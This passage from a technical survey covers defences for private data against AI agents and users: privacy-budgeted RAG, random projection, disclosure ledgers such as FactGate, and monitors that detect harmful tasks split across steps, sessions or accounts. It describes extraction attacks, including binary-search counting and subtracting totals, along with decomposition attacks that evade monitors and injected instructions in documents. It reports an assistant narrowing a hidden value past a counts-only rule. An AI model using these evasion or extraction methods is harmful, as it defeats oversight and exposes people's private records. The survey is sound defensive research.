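Koga and colleagues' system beat a model with no documents at a budget of about 10, but that budget covered only one question. By basic composition, 100 such questions would need a budget of 1,000. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the total by giving each document its own budget. Most questions concern only a few documents, so the system deducts only from those documents' budgets. When a document's budget runs out, the system excludes it from all later answers. If each document may contribute to M questions and each question uses ε_q,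 the total guarantee is M × ε_q, regardless of how many questions people ask.

MuRAG deducts budget from every document whose relevance score exceeds a fixed threshold, which wastes budget when far more documents pass than are needed for the answer. A second version, MuRAG-Ada, uses part of the budget to find a suitable threshold for each question.

Wu and colleagues tested both versions with three small language models. They used 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, 400 linked questions about shared subjects, and 100 questions from patients. In the main tests, M was 1, so each document could be used for only one question.

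With a total budget of 10, MuRAG and MuRAG-Ada both beat a model without documents on most of the general-knowledge tests. Answering each question separately needed a budget above 1,000 to do as well. MuRAG did better on the unrelated questions and MuRAG-Ada on the linked ones. On the linked questions, only 17.6% of the documents that MuRAG retrieved were among the 50 most relevant, compared with 40.7% for MuRAG-Ada. Earlier questions had often used up the best documents before a follow-up question was asked. If a user keeps asking the same thing, only the first answer may be good, although the system can reuse that answer without using more of the budget.

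The budget can also run out for the whole collection. If each question uses 50 passages and each passage may be used only once, a company with 10,000 passages can answer at most 200 questions before they are all used up. The general-knowledge tests drew on about 20 million Wikipedia documents, so they never came close to this limit. Allowing each passage to be used five times (M = 5) would raise the limit to 1,000 questions, but it would either increase the total ε from 10 to 50 or keep the total at 10 and leave only 2 for each question.

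To test the protection, Wu and colleagues ran an attack that uses 30 tailored questions to find out whether a particular patient's record is in the collection. They scored it with the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a record in the collection above one outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was about 0.6 without protection and 0.5 with either version of it. The drop is in the right direction, but the attack was weak even without protection. It also tested only whether a record was present, not whether its contents could be recovered.

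### Random projection

Another defence gives better answers but has no mathematical privacy guarantee. In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) multiply the vector for each passage and question by the same secret matrix of random numbers. This shortens a vector of perhaps 2,048 numbers to 100 while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. The retriever still finds relevant passages, but may choose a similar passage instead of the best match. Yao and colleagues prove that the projection roughly preserves similarity, but they don't prove a limit on what an attacker can learn, and the method has no privacy budget.

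They compared it with Koga and colleagues' voting method on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The attacker tried each question up to ten times. F1 measures how closely the answers match the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Protection | Qwen3-4B: F1 | Qwen3-4B: leakage | Llama3-1B: F1 | Llama3-1B: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 21.3% | 97.2 | 37.9% |
| Private voting, ε = 1 | 88.4 | 2.8% | 1.7 | 1.8% |
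| Private voting, ε = 10 | 93.5 | 2.9% | 42.4 | 2.1% |
| Random projection | 95.4 | 2.1% | 66.7 | 2.2% |

With both models, random projection gave better answers than private voting and leaked a similar amount. It took about 9 seconds per answer, compared with 259 for private voting, which has to run the model once for each group of documents. But on a collection of web text, random projection leaked 23 items, while private voting with ε = 1 leaked none.

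Yao and colleagues also tried two attacks that adapt their questions over up to 200 rounds. These recovered 60% and 75% of the targeted passages from an unprotected system, but only 3% and 0% with random projection. The measure looks unreliable, though, because the attacks also scored 30% and 37% against a model that had no access to the documents. The passages came from a public dataset that may have been in the model's training data. Retrieval barely improved the answers in this test, raising F1 from 28.7 to 29.9, and F1 with random projection was 28.6, so the test is weak evidence on whether the defence preserves the value of having the documents.

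In one example, someone asked which of two film directors was born first. The protected system gave the correct order but invented both birth dates. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the real dates stayed private and an attacker might believe the false ones. The same protection might also mislead an employee who asks when a contract expires.

Yao and colleagues argue that a worst-case guarantee may be more than an owner needs to stop today's attacks. This is reasonable when the alternative is ε = 10, a weak guarantee that already reduces accuracy. But random projection changes only which passages the retriever selects. In a standard RAG system, the language model still receives the real text of those passages, and the method doesn't limit how much of it a new attack or a long series of ordinary questions could extract.

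## Can a system keep count of what it has already released?

A company that wants to keep giving exact answers can limit the total it gives out by keeping a disclosure ledger, a running record of what it has already released to a task, user or group. The ledger measures only quantity, unlike query auditing, and the system refuses further requests once the total reaches a limit. A ledger offers none of the protection of differential privacy.

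### What to count

The simplest ledgers count requests, rows or bytes. Suppose an agent asks for the total of a million salaries, then for a page of 100 customer records, then for the same page again.

| Request | Requests | Rows returned | Records not used before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of a million salaries | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Page of 100 customer records | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| The same page again | 1 | 100 | 0 |

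Counting requests gives all three the same weight. Counting rows gives the repeated page 100 times the weight of the total, although the agent learns nothing new from the page and the total draws on a million people's pay. Counting bytes has the same faults, and the count also changes with the file format.

If a system counts the distinct records behind each answer, it doesn't count the same page twice when a user requests it again. But this method makes a total over all the records look like by far the most revealing request, even though the total reveals almost nothing about any one person. No single count works for both bulk copying and statistics, so a system probably needs to keep several.

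### Three budgets for one task

FactGate, the ledger system for data agents, keeps three counts. It sits between the agent and a frozen copy of the company's reporting data. Before the agent can start, a person approves a task that specifies the tables, columns and rows it may use and sets a limit for each count. The first count is of distinct values shown to the agent. The second is of the underlying facts used to produce the answers, where a fact is either the existence of a row or the content of one cell. The third is of distinct questions answered. Each new condition in a query counts as one question, and so does each new combination of a query and its result.

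For each budget B, let K be the set of items already in the ledger and F the set that a new query involves. FactGate answers only if

|K| + |F \ K| ≤ B

where F \ K means the items in F that are not already in K. An item therefore costs something only the first time.

*FactGate* illustrates this with a five-row table with columns for ID, department and amount. The first query retrieves the ID and amount of everyone in department S, and three rows match. The result shows six values, two for each row, but the query uses twelve facts because each row contributes its existence, department, ID and amount. The query counts as two questions, one for the condition "department is S" and one for the query with its result. The later queries cover the same data.

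| Query | Values shown | Facts used | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID and amount for department S | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| The same data in two queries, one per column | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A page with two of the three rows | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first query with a condition on the amount | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An exact repeat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 7 |

If the budgets are 6, 12 and 7, the task has now used all of them, and FactGate refuses a query about department T. The order of the queries does not change the total. If the agent had started with the two single-column queries, they would have used 6, 12 and 3, and the combined query would then have added only one more question.

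### Counting before releasing

FactGate runs each query but doesn't let the agent fetch the result until it has worked out which items are new and, in a single step, checked all three budgets and updated the ledger. If it released results before counting them, an agent could exceed a budget by sending fifty queries at once, each of which fitted what remained before the others were counted. When two queries finish together, FactGate updates the ledger for one, then recalculates the other against the new total. A query that doesn't fit uses none of the three budgets, and the task stays open for narrower queries.

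Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. If each subtask had its own budget, ten of them could release ten times as much. FactGate counts every subtask against the original task's ledger, and a subtask's permissions can't be wider than its parent's. In one scripted test with a limit of five questions, a subtask and its parent each ran a count that used two of the five, and the parent ran another query that used the last one. FactGate then refused the subtask's next count. In a randomised test with 718 attempted releases, some simultaneous, across 24 families of tasks, no family exceeded its limits.

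### Tests against simpler counters

The main test used a fixed sequence of 100 queries on a small table of expenses. The queries look up receipts, page through lists, reword the same conditions and repeat the same totals. Together they involve 10 distinct values, 18 underlying facts and 27 distinct questions. Row-level security answered all 100 because it keeps no count of what it has released. FactGate had budgets of 7 values, 12 facts and 18 questions, or 70% of each total, rounded down. It answered the first 36 queries, refused the 37th and released nothing more.

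A more informative comparison gave simpler controls the same 70% allowance, measured in each control's own units. It ran the queries in three orders: as written, shuffled, and with those that add new facts first.

| Limit | Queries answered | Underlying facts released, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| FactGate's three budgets | 36–46 | 12 |
| 175 rows | 55–73 | 18 |
| 70 queries | 70 | 18 |
| 7 distinct values shown | 76–78 | 18 |

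FactGate's limit was 12 facts, so stopping at 12 shows that the software works, but not that 12 is a safe number. A company could also set lower row or query limits. By the paper's arithmetic, a limit of 66 rows or 36 queries would have stopped the original sequence at the same point as FactGate, with 12 facts released. But with the new facts first, the same limits would have allowed all 18 to be released. An attacker can choose the order, so this is an advantage for FactGate, although it also answered far fewer queries.

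### An agent that could read refusals

*FactGate* also reports 36 runs in which an off-the-shelf AI coding assistant wrote its own queries on a ten-row expense table. Half the runs used row-level security alone, and half used FactGate with budgets of 10 values, 18 facts and 12 questions, which nobody told the assistant about.

In half of the runs under each control, the assistant had the honest task of listing the receipts of at least 1,000 and counting all the receipts. It first counted the rows, then tried to list them all. FactGate refused the full list in all nine of its runs, and the assistant then asked only for the larger receipts. All 18 runs gave the right answer, with a median of five steps under each control. The assistant typically saw 14 distinct values with row-level security, while FactGate's ledger recorded six.

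In the other runs, the assistant had to find the largest expense, which was 1,910, under a written rule that allowed only counts. It asked how many expenses were above a certain amount, then raised or lowered the amount depending on the answer. Each count can halve the range of possible values. With row-level security, the assistant made about 20 counts and narrowed the range, typically to a width of 0.4.

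FactGate answered only six counts. The opening count of all receipts used one question from a budget of 12, and each of the next five used two, which left one. In seven runs the remaining range was 625 wide, and in the other two it was 6,250 or 10,000. The budget stopped the search before it found the exact value, which the written rule could not do because it allowed counting. But this was one small table, and the result depended heavily on the size of the budget. In a scripted version with 24 questions, the search found the exact value after 11 counts.

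### What the ledger can't see

FactGate's default budget is 128 questions, enough for 64 counts at two questions each. Each count can halve the range of possible values, so 64 counts can recover any 64-bit value, including any 19-digit account number. A whole-number salary below a million takes only 20 counts, so the same budget could reveal the exact salaries of about three people, even though no answer contains a salary.

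The ledger also does not register that subtracting one permitted total from another reveals Lindqvist's salary. By FactGate's rules, the company total uses 24 facts, the existence of twelve rows and their twelve salaries. The total without Legal adds eleven more, the departments of the other employees. Together the totals use two values, 35 facts and three questions, which fits within the limits of any task that allows an ordinary report on department costs. *FactGate* states that it does not limit inference and that companies need other controls, such as minimum group sizes or differential privacy, where small groups matter. Refusals also leak a little information, and they count against a separate allowance that subtasks do not share, so more subtasks mean more refusals to learn from.

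The limits also apply to each approved task separately, so two tasks on the same table each get a full budget and can together release twice as much. A task approved after the next data update also gets a full budget, even if nothing in the table has changed. People can likewise get more than one task's limit allows by pooling answers from separate tasks.

### The price of exact counting

A new query through FactGate took between 21.8 and 144 times as long as the same query sent directly to the database. The highest ratio came from a small query whose time rose from 0.9 to 130 milliseconds, a delay few people would notice. Queries that draw on many facts are more of a problem. One returned only three rows but used 1.2 million facts, and it took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.03. Most of the time in such cases goes into working out which facts an answer used. Checking a million new facts against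 a ledger that already held a million took a median of 163 milliseconds.

The shared ledger is also a bottleneck, because subtasks have to update it one at a time. A single ledger handled about 29 new queries per second on a laptop. When 50 queries arrived at once, about one in eight failed without returning a result or adding to the ledger's count, though all of those succeeded when the agent tried again. Data agents that explore a database with thousands of small queries would have to wait.

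FactGate rejects any query for which it has no counting rule, including queries with conditions joined by "or" and queries that contain other queries. An AI model that had not been given these restrictions wrote queries for 40 new reporting questions, and FactGate accepted 22 of them. The test did not check whether the accepted queries were correct, or whether the model could have rewritten the rejected ones. FactGate accepted none of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard benchmark for business analysis. It suits routine reports much better than the open-ended exploration that many companies want agents for.

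### Weighting facts by how much they identify

FactGate counts every fact equally, so an employee's department counts as much as their salary. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PlanTwin, that gives different disclosures different weights. PlanTwin lets an AI model in the cloud plan work on private files without reading them. Local software sends the model a short description of each file or other object, such as its type, its role and its links to others, and then carries out the plan itself. A detailed enough description could identify the object.

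PlanTwin therefore keeps a separate budget for each object o. If Δₜ(o) is the cost of what the system newly discloses about o in round t, the amount used after T rounds is

B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δ_T(o)

and the software makes a further disclosure costing Δ only if

B(o) + Δ ≤ τ(o)

where τ(o) is the object's limit. Each cost is the sum of fixed weights for the details disclosed. By default, an object's type costs 0.5, its sensitivity 1, its role 2 and each link to another object 3. Revealing that a file contains code, handles payments and depends on another file costs 5.5. With a limit of 5, the software would withhold the link. Repeating a detail costs nothing, as in FactGate.

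Yu and colleagues tested how often an attacker could match a description to the right file among 15 candidates. The attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time by guessing, 33.5% with the type alone, 78.6% with the type and role, and 94.1% with the full description. They treat this as evidence that a budget is necessary, but they ran the test without one. Releasing the type and role together uses only 2.5 of the budget, so the limit would have to be below 2.5 to block that combination. When they cut the limits to a quarter of their default, the quality score of the plans fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

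They call the budget a practical rule, not a full guarantee, but they also offer a proof that if N objects fit the description at first, at least N × e^(−τ) should still fit when the budget runs out. The proof requires each detail's weight to be at least ln b, where b is the largest number of groups into which that detail can divide the objects. The default weights don't satisfy this. Even a detail that divides objects into two groups needs a weight of at least 0.69, but type, which has six possible values, has a weight of only 0.5.

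Another, deeper flaw in the proof is its assumption that when a detail divides the objects into b groups, the target's group contains at least 1/b of them. If 99 of 100 files contain code and one is a log, the file type alone identifies the log, because its group has one member rather than the at least 50 implied by the assumption. Unusual records therefore have the least protection, as in the census.

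Legitimate work also depleted the budgets. When Yu and colleagues carried them over across 58 tasks, average plan quality barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.767. But on coding tasks, which repeatedly involved the same files, average quality fell from 0.75 to 0.52, and the software excluded eight objects altogether.

PlanTwin sets limits for each object but doesn't cap the total, so an attacker could collect a little about every object in a large collection without reaching any limit. FactGate sets limits for each task, which means an agent could use its whole budget on one person. A company worried about both risks could combine the two kinds of limits, but it would have twice as many to set.

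### Who sets the limit?

*FactGate* leaves the limits to the data's owner, who should set them at a level that would be acceptable even if the agent used them in full. This is fairly easy for tasks that read records, because the owner can multiply the number of rows the job needs by the number of columns. A help-desk call needs one name and one salary, so its limit is two values, while a payroll run needs 24.

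Statistics are harder to limit this way. The company total uses every salary, so the limit on underlying facts has to allow the whole column. It then only stops the agent from using other data, and the limit on questions has to restrict what the agent learns about the salaries. One of FactGate's default settings, which allows two million values and 128 questions, is loose enough that an agent could copy a table of 100,000 rows and 16 columns (1.6 million values) in 100 pages without exceeding either limit.

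Tighter limits block honest work. In one test, the owner set a budget of 1.45 million facts in advance for a reporting job that turned out to need about 2% more, so FactGate refused one of the job's 23 permitted queries. Doubling the budget let them all through. But in a simulation of eight budget sizes, doubling was also the first setting that let the counting attack find the largest expense. The job and the attack used different data, so the match may be a coincidence, but none of the eight settings both allowed all the honest queries and stopped the attack.

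Measuring information directly doesn't remove this conflict. The ledger in *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) counts the information released in nats, and a random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats. With a limit of 4 nats, the paper's bound on leaking such a code is 0.34. With a limit of 16, which barely affected the quality of the answers, the bound guarantees nothing, because 16 nats is more than the whole code contains. The median answer used 10 nats, so a limit low enough to give much protection would interfere with most answers. The paper advises users to base the limit on the inference risk they accept, which is sensible but assumes they can judge that risk.

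A legitimate large job can get its own approval. The payroll clerk keeps the same everyday limit and gets a task with a budget of 24 values that expires after payday. This avoids blocking the clerk, as a flat daily cap would, but the approver has to judge whether the stated purpose is real and whether the job needs that much data. FactGate also requires a person to approve every subtask, which could mean dozens of decisions for one large job. More approvals won't necessarily add protection, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often approved unsafe requests.

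An agent that runs out of budget before finishing a legitimate job can narrow its queries or ask for a new task. Since the new task starts with an empty ledger, the approver needs to see what earlier tasks released to the same person. Otherwise the help-desk worker could still copy the staff table through twelve approved tasks that each release one record.

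## Can a monitor recognise the purpose of many harmless-looking actions?

A disclosure ledger records how much each person has taken, but not why. If the payroll clerk prepares the monthly pay run and a help-desk worker copies the staff table, the ledger shows twelve records for each of them. A stateful monitor, which uses earlier requests as well as the current one, can try to tell them apart by judging aggregate intent, the goal that best explains a group of actions.

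### Weighing one explanation against another

A volume alarm goes off when a count passes a limit, regardless of why. A monitor that assesses aggregate intent also considers how the actions fit together. If a help-desk worker opens 40 records in a day and each one matches a phone call, the calls explain the activity. If the worker opens 12 records in alphabetical order in one minute when no calls are coming in, copying is the better explanation, even though the count is lower.

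Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. If A is the set of actions, C is the goal of copying and H is honest work, then

P(C | A) / P(H | A) = [P(A | C) / P(A | H)] × [P(C) / P(H)]

Suppose one shift in 1,000 involves copying, half of all copiers open the records in this way, and one honest shift in 100,000 produces the same pattern. A copier is 50,000 times as likely as an honest worker to produce the pattern, so the odds are about 50 to 1 that a worker who produces it is copying.

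Instead of calculating this, most monitors that researchers have tested ask a language model to read the actions and give an opinion, but the same limit applies to them. When two goals lead to the same actions equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the actions are no evidence for either goal over the other. The finance manager and the curious analyst ask for the same two totals. A monitor might tell them apart by their job titles, or by a report that the manager is due to deliver, but not by their queries.

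### Comparing people with their usual behaviour

Many companies already use a simpler method, insider-threat analytics software, which learns from activity logs what is normal for a person or a group of similar people and scores any departure from it. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, define an insider threat as anyone whose use of authorised access harms the organisation, deliberately or not.

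Microsoft's Purview software adds up the data a user has sent out through all channels over the past 30 days. It assigns a risk score if the total is unusual for the organisation or for the user's peers, according to cloudscout.one's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal*. Handsontek's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* says users count as peers if they use the same shared sites, belong to the same team or have similar job titles.

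A baseline of this kind would probably have flagged Manning's bulk download of diplomatic cables. It works less well for the twelve-employee company, where the only lawyer has no peers to be compared with. It also measures how unusual someone's behaviour is, which is a poor guide to their purpose. It can flag a clerk who is covering for a sick colleague and miss someone who has taken files home every week for years.

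Most published tests use the CERT dataset of synthetic logs from Carnegie Mellon University. One version covers 1,000 employees and 32,770,222 activities, of which 7,316, or about one in 4,500, are abnormal, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). A detector that caught every abnormal activity and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would raise about 45 false alarms for each abnormal activity it caught.

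*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports error rates on part of the same data. Its unit is the user-day, one person's activity on one day, and 1.26% of user-days were malicious. A detector based on fixed rules and thresholds raised about 80 false alarms a day. Requiring supporting evidence from other logs cut this to about six. About 22.5% of the user-days flagged by the most precise configuration were malicious. Another detector raised a false alarm about once every two days, but it caught almost nobody.

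The paper calls CERT a real company's data, but it is synthetic. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the logs also contain little variety in behaviour and leave out staged preparation for a theft and the chat threads and shared pages that modern offices produce. The error rates could be quite different in a real company.

Beadles and Cain found that their model detected short attacks mainly because there was activity where there was usually none, and that the amount of activity helped only with longer attacks. The analyst who subtracts two totals during working hours gives neither signal, because activity is normal at that time and the subtraction adds little to it.

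### Monitors that read one conversation

A sequential monitor rereads a conversation as it grows and judges each new request together with the earlier ones. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tested this on DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks. Each harmful task has a version split into steps that look harmless. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. A monitor built from a small language model with carefully written instructions stopped 93% of them, at a tenth of the cost and half the delay of stronger monitors. The paper calls the problem "surprisingly easy" and reports that the monitor remained effective when unrelated tasks were mixed in.

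*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports less encouraging results. It used only 50 tasks, in areas such as fraud and harassment, and asked leading models whether the person behind a series of steps was malicious. They were right up to 86% of the time, but their accuracy fell drastically when the series included unrelated harmless steps. More capable models weren't reliably better, and neither were groups of models voting together. The two papers used different tasks and instructions, so their results may differ only because a monitor needs tuning for the kind of misuse it will face. That tuning is difficult for a company that doesn't know what misuse to expect.

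### Monitors that follow one account

People can start new conversations, so the next step is to keep evidence across all of an account's conversations. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) first tried showing a model the user's most recent requests. This failed when the user sent enough harmless requests to push the revealing ones out of view.

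The researchers' improved defence gives every request a harm score and saves each user's highest-scoring requests, up to 30. With each new request, a model reads the saved ones and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. For Llama-3-70B, the AUC (here the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one) rose from 0.71 when it judged requests separately to 0.86 with the saved list. For a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in harmless requests still raised every tested model's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged.

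*Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should track what a user has become able to do across all sessions instead of trying to infer intent. For data, that would mean tracking what the user already holds. Query auditing does something similar when it refuses the second total because the two totals together would reveal Lindqvist's salary. This avoids guessing at motives, but it treats the finance manager and the curious analyst alike.

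A company could also have a model check the full history for attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this with checking each session alone and with checking only up to 50 fragments that a ranking program had picked out as the most surprising. All three methods used the same language model. The test had 26 attacks spread over many sessions, 14 cases of ordinary work and 14 cases of honest work that resembled an attack, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request to approve. A second version of the test made the attacks harder to recognise.

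| What the model read | Attacks caught | Harder version | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

In one of the attacks, which resembles data reconstruction, someone asks many innocent questions whose answers together reveal private information, such as an organisation chart or the structure of a database. The model given the full history missed this attack in both versions, although no history filled more than 15% of the text it could read at once. The model given selected fragments caught it both times. So a model can miss a pattern spread across harmless messages even when it has all the evidence.

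There are too few cases, though, to show a reliable difference between the methods. Azarafrooz calls the results directional and notes that nobody had tuned the instructions. The false alarms are still a concern, because even the best method flagged three of the 14 harmless cases that looked like attacks.

### Monitors that compare accounts

Someone who divides a task among several accounts leaves only part of the evidence in each, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for related requests across all accounts as they arrive. It handles each request in four steps.

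1. **Score.** A language model reads the request and the conversation so far and gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, as in a document chatbot.
3. **Cluster.** The monitor compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests from all accounts.
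4. **Escalate.** If the request has a high score, or its cluster has built up enough suspicion from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious related ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

The monitor adds the k highest suspicion scores in a cluster and compares the sum with a threshold. It also requires at least k earlier requests to have scored above a minimum. Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 1. If three requests from different accounts each score 0.4, their scores add up to 1.2, so the next related request goes to the second model. A monitor that looked at one conversation at a time and acted only on scores above 0.8 would have let all of them pass.

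Comparing a request with the cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and the second model reads only a small share of the traffic. About 99% of requests therefore had almost no extra delay.

The researchers tested the monitor on forbidden tasks divided among accounts and hidden in ordinary traffic from coding and web-browsing agents. They compared it with a monitor that used the same language model but saw one conversation at a time.

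| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts helped at both traffic levels. At 100 to 1, it let the monitor catch about 11 more campaigns in every hundred at the same false-positive rate, and it halved the false-positive rate needed to catch 85%. But a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so these figures don't show how many campaigns the monitor stopped.

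Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. The final version draws on several related clusters and removes duplicates from their lists. It refused harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while extra text within a single conversation helped only at first.

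### How many of the flags are wrong?

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 1,470 of them. Spending five minutes checking each one would take about 15 full-time staff. Without those checks, 1,470 honest users would have a request refused every day.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common misuse is. The table below assumes that the monitor still catches 65.8% of campaigns and raises one flag for each campaign it catches.

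| Campaigns per 100,000 harmless conversations | Caught | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 658 | 31% |
| 100 | 66 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 7 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.04% |

With ten campaigns a day, reviewers would go through more than 200 flags for each correct one. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007% for half the flags to be correct. These figures would improve if a campaign triggered several flags. However, the monitor did worse when harmful conversations were rarer, so the lower rows may overstate its performance.

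The company can tolerate more false alarms if a flag has mild consequences. A question such as "Which call is this for?" takes an honest help-desk worker a few seconds to answer, whereas a locked account could keep them from working all afternoon.

### Honest groups that act alike

False alarms affect some users more than others. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied groups of accounts that jointly copy a language model's abilities. The monitor had no payment or network details, so it could connect accounts only through their questions. Each week, it looked for a group whose questions were more distinctive as a set than those of any ordinary group in earlier weeks.

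Khilar developed three versions of the monitor on old chat logs, then ran them unchanged on 17 later weeks. They caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. This rate counts weeks, so it isn't comparable with the 1.47% of conversations. But when ten accounts ran a standard set of maths questions as a legitimate test of the model, the monitors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks, because they detected a coordinated change of topic, whatever the reason for it.

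The simulated campaigns also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no monitor could detect enough of them to be useful while keeping false alarms tolerable. At a large provider, their share would be much smaller than 2.5%.

A short proof shows why a better model can't fully solve this. Suppose an honest group appears in a share π of weeks and behaves exactly like a group of thieves. A monitor that catches the thieves with probability c must also flag the honest group with probability c, so it raises false alarms in at least π × c of the weeks without a theft. If the company allows false alarms in at most a share α of those weeks, then

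c ≤ α / π

If auditors go through all the staff records in one week out of ten and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch at most 10% of thefts that look like audits. If auditors do this every week, the limit is 1%. The monitor can exceed these limits only if the company gives it information that distinguishes thefts from audits, such as a list of approved audits.

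### When should the monitor step in?

A monitor should raise an alarm before the data has left, since it can't be brought back, but not so early that it stops someone who has done nothing wrong. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) score monitors on this timing in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their October 2026 benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools.

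Each harmful conversation has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one example with 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

The table shows how one language model, Gemma 4, performed in four monitoring roles on harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps. Each column uses the threshold that gave the best result while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

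| Monitor | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| Sees the conversation, judges what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |
| Sees the conversation, judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out relevant quotes, then judges those | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that judged the combined purpose of the tasks flagged the most conversations but had the worst timing of the four. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. Some were only slightly early, since this monitor often reacted to the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. DecomposedHarm's original scoring gives full credit for early flags, so its 93% success rate doesn't show whether the monitor waited for evidence.

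The exact positions are somewhat uncertain because language models marked the start of the window, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 conversations checked. Choosing thresholds on separate data also lowered Gemma's timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

The monitors also raised false alarms. With most models, those that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. They seem to have reacted partly to the topic of the conversation.

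In the benchmark's other type of attack, the user is innocent and the harmful instruction is hidden in a document or email that the agent reads. The monitor that judged what the tasks added up to had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. The monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985, and its first flag fell inside the window 95% of the time. This should matter for data agents, because a request can be innocent when the agent's actions are harmful. The manager who wanted a table of department costs never asked for Lindqvist's salary. The harm came from the agent's subtraction, so a monitor that read only the request would find nothing wrong.

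The harm window is harder to define for data. When the analyst subtracts one total from another, there is no evidence until the second query, and answering that query completes the harm, so the monitor has to act before the answer is returned. Bulk copying has no clear start, and Xie and colleagues warn that the owner of a document collection often can't detect it until much of the collection is exposed.

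### What a test of data access would need

Most of these tests concern cyberattacks or other harmful tasks, not data extraction. Azarafrooz's benchmark includes only a handful of attempts to piece together private information, too few to establish an error rate. The accounts in Khilar's paper copy a model's abilities rather than records.

The same general design should work for a data-access monitor, which could collect weak evidence across sessions and accounts and send only a few cases to a more expensive model. The same false-alarm calculations apply to any monitor.

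The detection rates probably don't carry over. Part of a cyberattack may keep some trace of its purpose even when it looks like routine engineering, and the monitors depend on those traces to give it a higher score. Opening Abara's record gives no such trace. Suppose the analyst has made 400 permitted queries, all equally unsuspicious, and the monitor saves 30 of them. The chance that it saves both of the totals that reveal Lindqvist's salary is

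(30 × 29) / (400 × 399) ≈ 0.5%

A data monitor would need to choose queries by how they combine, perhaps with the linear algebra used in query auditing. Clustering has a similar weakness, because it would probably group the queries for the two salary totals with every other question about salary costs.

A proper test would pair each theft with honest work that uses the same queries. It would match the help-desk worker's copying with a payroll run, and the analyst's subtraction with the finance manager's cost report. Researchers could run the monitor once with the queries alone and once with the queries plus facts a company would have, such as job titles, phone logs and approved tasks. If the monitor did no better with those facts, it would be responding to the pattern of queries rather than their purpose.

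The harmless traffic would have to include activity from paydays, audits and data agents exploring a database, because these are the most likely causes of false alarms. Thefts would have to be rare. The attacks that Qi and colleagues compared could supply the harmful traffic for document collections. CERT can't supply the rest, because its logs cover logins, files, email, web use and devices, not database queries and their answers.

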